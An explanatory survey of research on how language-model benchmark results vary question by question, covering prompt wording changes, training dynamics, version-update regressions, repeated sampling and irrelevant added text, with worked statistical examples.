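Some of these changes are severe. The default setting for typos gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, while Yu and colleagues altered at most about 10% of words in their French test. The table also reports only the worst result in each group. The word-level group has six changes and the other groups have three each, so the first column had more chances to include a bad result. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues expect it to do better with more.

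A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues measured how similar the rankings were with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap places. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation ranged from 0.63 for added blank lines to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, so most changes did more than swap one neighbouring pair. But some of the models had similar scores to begin with, so rerunning the original test might have reordered them too.

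Differences between prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions dominated on the other four benchmarks.

### What single runs leave out

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once, so the prompt part also contains any variation that a rerun would have shown. Suppose a model has a success probability of 0.9 on half of the versions of every question and 0.7 on the other half. The full breakdown has three terms:

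total variance = item part + systematic effect of wording + variation between identical runs

Here the variance between questions is 0, because all the questions have the same average. Wording contributes 0.01 and variation between runs contributes 0.15, so wording accounts for about 6% of the total variance. But an evaluator with only one run per version would attribute almost all of the variance to wording.

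Romanou and colleagues give this three-part formula themselves and call their prompt share an upper bound. They assume that variation between runs is negligible because the models' output was nearly deterministic. This is plausible for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature 0, although numerical differences between runs can remain. Running even some of the prompts twice would have shown how close the bound is to the true value.

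Chance clearly doesn't explain the failures in at least one case. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied the damaged words into their code, for example writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", so the programs wouldn't run.

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, reduced chance variation by running seven models at temperature 0 and allowing each to produce only one token. They added one unrelated word, such as "banana", to the end of 900 questions. The accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 59.1% to 45.9%, more than ten times the standard error of the change. GPT-5-nano lost 4.4 points, and the small drop for Llama-3.2-1B could be due to chance. When the models could write freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant, so these large drops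 may not occur in ordinary use.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, compared real models' results with what would happen if every question had the same chance of success. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets in 24 settings. If a model had an independent 80% chance of success in every setting, it would get a given question right in all 24 less than 0.5% of the time. On IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the models scored between 95 and 97%. They gave the same answer in all 24 settings on 81 to 94% of the reviews, compared with 33 to 54% if their errors had been spread evenly. The real models were therefore much closer to getting most questions right every time. However, this measure counts an answer as consistent even if it is always wrong, and it mixes the effects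 of wording and sampling because some settings changed the temperature.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are largely robust on tasks they have mastered, and that researchers may not need to measure robustness as much. This may be compatible with a prompt share of one half on Brittlebench, because the share doesn't measure how many questions are affected. At 96% accuracy, a prompt share of one half could mean that the model answers 8% of questions correctly in only half of their versions, compared with 32% of questions at 80% accuracy. As scores rise, wording can cause a larger share of the remaining errors while affecting fewer questions.

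The two studies differ on whether some changes are worse than others. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no kind of change had much effect on average performance, and they describe the changes as interchangeable sources of noise. On Brittlebench, quotation marks halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, while paraphrasing did not lower it. If the first finding holds, knowing what an evaluator changed won't help much to predict which answers will fail, even if every failure is perfectly repeatable.

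### Repeated trials on near-identical problems

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, ran the same prompts many times, so we can test whether chance explains their results. They used a simple problem that gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice. Four variants differ only in the numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters are mentioned first.

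"Alice in Wonderland" tests models on variants of a question about how many sisters Alice's brother has. It reports at least 30 trials of each variant per model and type of instruction, and 60 in its main example, GPT-4 from June 2023. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister, so its average success rate of 0.48 doesn't describe either variant.

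Chance isn't a reasonable explanation for a gap this large, even if the researchers had picked this example from thousands of comparisons. If GPT-4 had a success probability of 0.48 on all four variants, the best and worst would differ by about 13 percentage points on average over 60 runs each, and the probability of three or fewer correct answers on a given variant would be less than one in a trillion. The pattern also appeared with three different sets of instructions.

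The low temperature of 0.1 may have made the gap look larger. At that setting, the software raises each token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling. If the outcome depended on a single choice between two tokens, raising the right one's probability from 40% to 60% before this step would raise the model's success rate from 2% to 98%. The numbers would still have a real effect, but the underlying change could be fairly modest. Nezhurina and colleagues report the same main pattern at other settings.

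Control problems also tested whether the models had trouble with the numbers or the family relationships themselves. One kept the same numbers of brothers and sisters but asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Models that had failed the original did well on this and the other controls, and the large differences between variants mostly disappeared. The failures therefore depended on the combination of the question and the numbers. Repeating a failed variant and taking the most common answer wouldn't help, because the most common answer was wrong.

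Models trained to reason at length did better on average, but many still scored very differently from one variant to the next. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 but only 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem about friends.

Some of the smaller gaps are much weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording. On a harder version about circles of colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview scored below 0.6 on one variant and above 0.8 on another. If its success probability was 0.7 on all six variants and each had the minimum of 30 runs, chance alone would separate the best score from the worst by about 0.21 on average. More runs on those two variants would show whether the difference is real.

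## The same gap across model size, training and repeated attempts

An aggregate curve can also plot performance against the amount of training, the size of the model or the number of attempts at each question. These curves are often very regular. Developers plan how large a model to train using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate average performance to model size and training data. Progress on a single question or token is much less regular, and a model can get worse at some questions while its average improves.

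### Learning one token at a time

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of real text. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows as that probability shrinks. Averaged over a large body of text, loss typically follows a power law:

average loss = E + k × a^(−α)

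Here a is the amount of training, the amount of data or the size of the model, E is the level that the loss approaches, and k and α are constants. Each doubling of a reduces the difference between the loss and E by the same proportion.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, investigated whether this smooth decline is made up of sudden improvements on single tokens. They tracked the loss on the same tokens throughout training and fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to each one:

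loss at step t = final loss + drop / (1 + e^(λ(t − τ)))

The curve starts on a high plateau, falls, and levels off at a lower one. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the fall, and λ sets how steep it is. The middle 80% of the fall takes about 4.4/λ steps.

How fast the average loss falls at any moment depends on how many tokens' losses are falling at that moment. Wang and colleagues lined tokens up by learning time and found that the falls had very similar shapes. They then gave every token the average shape, kept only the differences in learning time, and added the falls together. The result closely matched the real slope of the average loss. Its shape comes from the distribution of learning times, since progressively fewer tokens were learned later in training, roughly following a power law. This is close to the threshold model, with training in place of perturbation strength.

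The study covers more than 110 training runs. The largest models had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the most training text used was 300 billion tokens, but no run combined the two. The model trained on 300 billion tokens had 1.5 billion parameters. The 60 models used to study size had from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters and were each trained on 10 billion tokens. Another 50 runs varied the amount of data. The same reconstruction worked for training steps, data and model size.

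An experiment with artificial data gives more direct evidence because the researchers could choose how difficulty was distributed. They trained a model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, with equal numbers of each. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last, and its average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law. The threshold model also predicts a straight line when thresholds are evenly spread.

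### Whether fitting sigmoids favours steps

Fitting a sigmoid doesn't force every token's loss to look abrupt, because a sigmoid with a small λ falls gradually. But it allows only one main change per token. If the loss on a token fell in two separate stages, the fitted sigmoid might show one broad fall covering both, or it might capture only the larger one.

The fitted curves add up to nearly the right total, but so would any set of curves that roughly followed each token's loss, so this is weak evidence for steps. Wang and colleagues describe the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main learning event from noisy data, and don't claim that losses follow it exactly. The losses for the 50 example tokens in their appendix look convincingly step-like, but the researchers picked those tokens for their strong signal.

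Comparing training runs gives better evidence. The loss on a given token fell at a similar time and in a similar way across runs with different random seeds, so the falls are not just noise. To learn how common single steps are, researchers could fit gradual and multi-stage curves to the same tokens and see which best predicts measurements left out of the fit.

An earlier theory derives the power law in average performance from skills that are each learned all at once. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently used. If the share of tokens that depend on the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), the share that depends on skills beyond the first n is roughly proportional to n^−α. With α = 1, for example, a model that has learned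 10 skills lacks the one it needs on 5.8% of tokens. With 100 skills this falls to 0.6%, and with 1,000 to 0.06%.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way, with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network has to tell whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. Small neural networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law.

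The results for real language were less clear. The researchers measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for models in the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters by their count. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, and on others it declined gradually. Most tokens improved at several sizes. The theory can explain a gradual curve by assuming that the token depends on many skills, but that assumption makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

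Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They also note that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, which they could have checked with several training runs at each size. Both studies support the idea that a model learns different tokens at different times, which is enough to explain much of the smoothness, but they don't establish that it learns most tokens in a single step.

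### Larger models that do worse on some inputs

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tested whether larger models only add to what smaller ones can do, or also fail on some inputs that smaller ones get right. They used BERT, an early language model that developers typically adapted to classify text. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

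Developers pretrain BERT on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it on a specific task. Zhong and colleagues found that two copies of the same pretrained model fine-tuned with different random seeds disagreed on about 8% of inputs, although their accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Comparing one small model with one large model is therefore misleading. In one such comparison, the largest model beat the next largest on 7% of inputs and did worse on 4.5%, but much of this difference could have come from the choice of seeds.

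To average out the effect of random seeds, they trained 50 models at each of five sizes, pretraining ten from scratch and fine-tuning each of those five times. For each input, they could then compare the share of small models that got it right with the share of large models that did.

Even these shares vary by chance, so they built a random baseline, which serves the same purpose as a noise floor. The real comparison puts ten small pretrained models in one group and ten large ones in the other, while the baseline puts five of each size in each group. Both baseline groups have the same mix of sizes, so any difference between them is due to chance.

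The largest model's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points lower than the smallest model's on 4.22% of inputs. In the baseline, drops this large occurred on only 0.35%. The difference is about 3.9%, so the largest model was truly worse on at least about that share of inputs, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. This is a minimum because the method misses many smaller declines. The researchers chose the 40-point cut-off because it gave the highest estimate, but they calculate that this inflates the result by at most a tenth.

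The dataset's answers to some of these inputs were wrong, so the larger model may have been right on them. One of the researchers checked inputs that the small models nearly always got right and the large ones nearly always got wrong. These were mixed with ordinary inputs, and the researcher didn't know which were which. The dataset's answer was clearly correct for 66% of them, compared with 86% of the ordinary inputs. Errors in the dataset therefore explain only part of the decline. The researchers couldn't find a pattern in the remaining cases.

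The choice of seed also accounted for a larger share of the error in better models. Differences between training runs made up about 21% of the smallest model's error and 31% of the largest model's.

### Accuracy profiles

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, looked at the whole path from weak to strong models instead of only the two ends. They studied image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. For each picture they plotted an accuracy profile: the chance that a classifier labels this one picture correctly, against the classifier's average accuracy on all pictures. They sorted the profiles into four types:

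| Type | As average accuracy rises, accuracy on this picture |
|---|---|
| Easy | Is high from the start |
| Hard | Stays low |
| Compatible | Rises in step with the average |
| Non-monotone | Falls over part of the range |

One non-monotone picture shows corn cobs, which look like honeycomb at low resolution. Weak classifiers label the picture as honeycomb. Somewhat better ones can rule out honeycomb but can't confidently identify corn.

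The profile of a compatible picture is an average over training runs, and each run may learn the picture suddenly, so these profiles don't prove that classifiers learn some inputs gradually.

Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 pictures on which better classifiers did worse. As average accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these pictures fell by about 20 points. The researchers had selected the pictures because one type of classifier showed this decline on them, so the decline in that type proves little. But a second type with a different design showed the same decline, which chance selection wouldn't explain.

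The decline disappeared in classifiers pretrained on a larger set of images before learning CIFAR-10. Pretraining also removed most non-monotone profiles across the standard test set. Modern language models all go through extensive pretraining, but pretrained language models can still get worse on individual inputs. BERT did, and more recent models still lose correct answers when developers update them.

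### Lost answers in newer versions

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of open-weight models. The six updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points. Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the older models solved 121 to 296 tasks, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those.

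Each model answered each question once at temperature 0, so the losses are largely repeatable, apart from any that came from near-ties between tokens. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) uses repeated answers and applies the Reliable Change Index, a test from clinical psychology. The index is the change in an individual's score divided by the standard error of that change, and a value above 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable. For example, if an old model answers a question correctly in 16 of 20 runs and a new one in 9 of 20, the score falls by 35 percentage points, the standard error is about 14 points and the index is about −2.5. As with gaps between wordings, a reliable change is good evidence only for a question chosen in advance, since up to about 50 of 1,000 unchanged questions would pass the threshold by chance.

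Guessing also produces false losses on multiple-choice tests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for this by assuming that a model guesses at random, and independently each time, when it doesn't know the answer. With four options, it should make one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. A model that scores 800 out of 1,000 would then know about 733 answers and guess the other 267. If it guessed at the same 267 questions before and after an update, about 50 answers would go from right to wrong and about 50 from wrong to right, even though the model had learned and forgotten nothing. Real models often prefer a particular wrong answer, so the correction is only approximate.

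Models also gain and lose correct answers during a single training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that later training caused models to miss between 6.1% and 16% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, even though their overall performance improved. On average, models answered up to 25% of the questions in a benchmark correctly at some saved point in training but incorrectly at the end. The 25% figure is harder to interpret because each additional saved point gives the model another chance to answer correctly by luck. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at each of eight saved points, it would have about a 50% chance of being right at least once and then wrong at the end.

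Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, avoid counting single answers as right or wrong by estimating the success probability of each question at several points in training. They split the overall improvement into two parts:

net gain = rise from the starting level to the best level − fall from the best level to the current level

They take both parts for each question separately and then average over questions.

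The proposed explanation concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. If every attempt succeeds, none is better than the others, so the problem no longer affects training. Later changes to the model can then weaken its ability to solve that problem.

To test this, they collected successful attempts from a reinforcement learning run and trained two fresh copies of the original model to imitate them. One copy saw the attempts in their original order and the other saw them shuffled. These are the results, in percentage points, for Llama-3.2-3B on programming tasks:

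| Order of training data | Rise to best level | Fall from best level | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 29.4 |
| Shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 33.2 |

The copy trained in the original order learned more but also forgot more, and ended up worse. It improved without any detected setback on 31% of questions, compared with 47% for the shuffled copy. The best of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which can inflate the rise and the fall equally, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either fall alone. The original order led to more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task, though it gave a better final score in two of them. Mixing earlier successes back into training also reduced forgetting, both in these experiments and in reinforcement learning itself.

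### Repeated attempts

Another way to improve performance is to let a model try each problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt is correct. This is useful when a program can check the answers. If the model has a success probability of p on a problem and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k

The chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially, because each new attempt multiplies it by the same number. With p = 0.5, it halves with each attempt.

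The average over many problems can fall much more slowly. Suppose the problems' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp, from 0 to 1 = 1 / (k + 1)

We can see this without calculus by simulating each attempt with a random number between 0 and 1, and counting the attempt as a success if the number is below p. All k attempts fail only if p is the smallest of k + 1 random numbers (p itself and the k draws), and each of them is equally likely to be the smallest.

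For large k, 1/(k + 1) is close to 1/k, which is a power law. Ten times as many attempts reduce the failure rate only about tenfold:

| Attempts | Failure rate if every p = 0.5 | If p is spread from 0 to 1 | If p is spread from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 1.0% | 0.00003% |

As in averaged forgetting curves, progress slows because the easier problems drop out early and the hard ones remain. With success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, a problem still unsolved after 10 attempts has only a 1 in 12 chance of being solved on the next.

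The power law depends on the hardest problems. As the last column of the table shows, it disappears when problems with a success probability below 0.1 are removed, even though they make up only a tenth of the total. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. For large k, the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the number of problems with success probabilities near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. An even spread corresponds to b = 1. With b = 0.5, there are many more nearly impossible problems, and halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

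Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against existing results for Pythia models on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. As the number of attempts grew, the average followed a power law, while the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially. The exponential fall was nearly guaranteed because the attempts were independent. The more informative finding is that the success probabilities were concentrated near zero in the way a power law requires.

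That makes it possible to predict the benefit of further attempts from the distribution of success probabilities. In tests on simulated data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the average curve. But the most important problems are the hardest to measure. A problem with a success probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of producing no correct answer in 10,000 attempts, so it usually looks the same as an impossible one. If some problems really are impossible for the model, the average failure rate will eventually stop falling, even if the earlier curve shows no sign of levelling off.

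### Two clusters of training runs

Some aggregate curves are not smooth. Researchers have reported abilities, often called emergent abilities, that appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Most of these reports rely on a single training run at each size because training a large model is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that such a jump can appear even if the chance of acquiring the ability rises gradually with model size.

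In one study, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size they did 200 runs that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs getting almost everything right and others almost everything wrong. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy both increased gradually. But the most common result jumped from near failure to near success once the successful cluster became the larger one.

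Suppose 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 30% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like a breakthrough. There is a 20% chance of the opposite, which looks as if the larger model had lost the ability. The remaining half of the time, both models succeed or both fail, so nothing seems to change.

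Average accuracy can also fall while successful models keep improving, if a smaller share of training runs succeeds. In another task, models learned to count from one number to another and then had to produce longer sequences than they had seen in training. As Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider, average accuracy and the share of successful runs both fell and then recovered, while accuracy within the successful runs kept rising.

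All-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain the clusters. On the counting task, the researchers also measured the lowest probability a model gave to any correct token in a sequence. This measure can change gradually, but the results often still formed two groups. On the addition task, the successful cluster appeared abruptly when the networks reached a certain minimum depth or width, and the odds shifted more smoothly after that.

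The evidence for larger language models is more limited. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final layers to random values, and retrained it 20 times on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero on MMLU. At 10% the runs split into two clusters, and above 20% they all beat the 25% score expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B beat guessing in all 20 runs with the 10% mixture. The models in the low cluster had failed to learn the answer format, so the split is weak evidence of differences in subject knowledge. Resetting a few layers is also only a substitute for training a whole model from scratch, chosen because it takes less compute, and the researchers call for tests with full training runs.

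## Irrelevant text that changes answers but not the average

Early studies found that adding irrelevant text to a question often changes a model's answer, usually for the worse. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence, such as one about someone's shoe size, into each of 100 school math problems, and tested about 40 versions of each problem. The accuracy of Codex, an early OpenAI model, fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, and it solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than unrelated ones (to 80.7%).

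In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) strengthened the distraction by inserting more and more sentences from other math problems. The accuracy of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, fell from 63.5% to 47.5% with one added sentence, and to 12.0% when the added sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one. OpenAI's much stronger o3 fell only from 97.4% to 93.9%. When scores are this high, few changes in individual answers can cancel out in the average, though harder benchmarks leave room for more.

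### Meaningless text before the question

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study of how meaningless text affects individual answers. They made a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm", excluding strings common in English. They combined these pseudo-words into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each, or roughly 3,000 pseudo-words, and placed one text in a separate message before each question.

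The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science test GPQA, the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. They tested eight models with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting if it couldn't be turned off. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts, at a temperature of 1.

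For each question, they compared the success probability with and without the text:

change on a question = average success probability with the ten texts − success probability without added text

The average of these changes over all questions is the net change in accuracy. To stop increases and decreases from cancelling, the researchers also averaged the sizes of the changes and ignored their signs. They call this instability:

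average absolute change = sum of |change on each question| / number of questions

Another measure, worst-tail degradation, covers only the tenth of questions that lost the most:

worst-tenth loss = −(sum of the changes on those questions) / number of those questions

Here are some invented results for five questions:

| Question | Success probability without added text | With added text | Change |
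|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Expected accuracy is 71% in both conditions, so the net change is zero. The average absolute change is (0 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0) / 5 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. A tenth of five questions rounds up to one question, so the worst-tenth loss is the 60-point drop on question 2.

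Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise floor of both measures by simulating 1,000 experiments in which all the results came from the runs without added text, and then subtracted it. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this correction reduced the average absolute change from 6.7 points to 4.6 and the worst-tenth loss from 36.8 to 26.2. The measures can also miss real changes, because if one text makes a question easier and another makes it harder, the two effects cancel in the average over the ten texts.

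### Results by model

These are the results for MMLU-Pro, in percent for accuracy and percentage points for the rest:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Net change | Average absolute change | Worst-tenth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
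| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of cancellation. Its increases and decreases each amounted to about 2 points, so its average didn't change. GPT-5.4's changes were less balanced, with decreases of about 3.4 points and increases of about 1.3.

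GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. On all four benchmarks, its net change was at most 0.9 points, its average absolute change at most 4.9 and its worst-tenth loss at most 12.2. The largest worst-tenth loss in the study was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA. A tenth of that benchmark is only 19 questions, so this figure is uncertain, but chance selection doesn't explain it. When the researchers used half of the runs to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, the loss was 61.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.0 to 74.8. The same method gave a loss of 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro.

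The average wasn't always stable. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. A small average absolute change can also be misleading. GPT-4.1's average absolute change on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 points, but it answered 3.8% of those questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy couldn't fall much.

On MMLU-Pro, the 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that declined most together accounted for 88.3% of all the change. Chance would produce a similar concentration, so this figure does not show that a small group of questions is unusually fragile. In the simulated experiments for GPT-5.4, where the text had no effect, nearly all of the losses also fell in the 10% of questions that declined most, because chance mainly affects questions the model is unsure about.

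### Longer text affects different questions

Zhang and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro test with texts of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Even 10 tokens (about three pseudo-words) changed some success probabilities by more than the noise floor. Longer texts generally had larger effects, but GPT-5.5's worst-tenth loss stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000.

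The affected questions also changed. The researchers measured this with a Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the changes at two lengths follow a perfect rising line and around 0 if they are unrelated:

| Lengths compared | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 tokens | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 10 and 10,000 tokens | 0.08 | 0.24 |

If each question had a fixed length of irrelevant text at which the model began to fail, failures at 10 tokens and at 10,000 tokens would be clearly positively correlated. GPT-5.4's results look more as if the set of failed questions is drawn anew at each length.

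An obvious objection is that noisy estimates lower correlations. If two sets of estimates have independent errors, the relationship is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the correlation you would expect between two repetitions of the same measurement. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by randomly splitting the runs into two halves and correlating the changes measured in each. At 10,000 tokens, the correlation was 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for GPT-5.5. A standard correction for using only half the runs raises these to about 0.84 and 0.77.

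The changes at 10 tokens are smaller, so their reliability is probably lower. But for GPT-5.4, noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.08 only if the reliability at 10 tokens were about 0.03. This is very unlikely, because the 10-token results have a correlation of 0.59 with the 100-token results, and estimates that were nearly all noise wouldn't correlate so well with anything. For GPT-5.5, a reliability of 0.30 would be enough to reduce 0.5 to 0.24, and the corresponding correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a reliability about that low. The evidence that longer text affects different questions is therefore strong for GPT-5.4 and weaker for GPT-5.5.

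The comparisons probably all use the same runs without added text, and errors in those runs would push all four correlations up. The true overlap for GPT-5.4 would then be even smaller, but 0.59 and 0.54 would also be weaker evidence that the estimates at 10 tokens are reliable.

### The affected questions differ between models

The changes on MMLU-Pro were also unrelated across models, with an average correlation between pairs of models of 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02). Noise can't explain this either, because the estimates were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would have shown up as at least 0.22.

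Two models' lists of their 50 worst-hit questions had about 8 in common on average, slightly more than the 5 or so expected by chance. One possible reason is that several models are unsure about the same questions, which leaves more room for a change in either direction. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty was modestly linked to the size of a change but had almost no link to its direction.

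To see what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong answers to questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 61.6% of the errors that appeared with the added text and 36.8% of those that disappeared. Solving a different problem from the one asked made up 6.3% of the new errors and 21.1% of those that disappeared. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors that appeared or disappeared were wrong facts. The percentages are approximate because, with 20 runs per condition, some of these questions will have crossed the 20-point threshold by chance.

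One question asked for 22 / 2 + 9. Without added text, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then worked out that 11 + 9 is 20 and corrected itself. With the pseudo-words, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept that answer. Another question asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical line of symmetry. Without added text, the model chose Z, which isn't a vowel, and with the pseudo-words it correctly chose E.

### Reasoning helps, but added text can shorten it

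Even a little reasoning made answers much steadier. At the low setting, GPT-5.4 wrote about 130 tokens of reasoning per MMLU-Pro question, which closed most of the gap with GPT-5.5 on both measures. Its accuracy without added text also rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its average absolute change from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tenth loss from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, the worst-tenth loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning helps less when a model has to recall a fact.

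Raising reasoning effort from medium to high didn't reduce the worst-tenth loss for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 largely stopped making calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Long irrelevant text can also make a model reason less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each problem. These are their results on GPQA:

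| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 89.6 | 12,927 | 10,922 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 82.1 | 12,364 | 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 82.6 | 3,638 | 2,047 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 | 78.0 | 11,121 | 7,619 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 | 57.6 | 10,762 | 3,711 |

gpt-oss-120b's drop of more than 20 points occurred at its highest reasoning setting. In the pseudo-word study, the same model at high effort lost only 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro, though its reasoning also became about a fifth shorter. The two tests used different questions and added text of different length and content, so it isn't clear which difference explains the larger drop.

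Rodionov and colleagues found that the models skipped much of their checking when irrelevant text was added. On a set of math problems, Qwen3-32B then wrote about 12% fewer tokens before its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after it. The researchers also cut off the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and had it continue from there. Given identical reasoning up to that point, it finished within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

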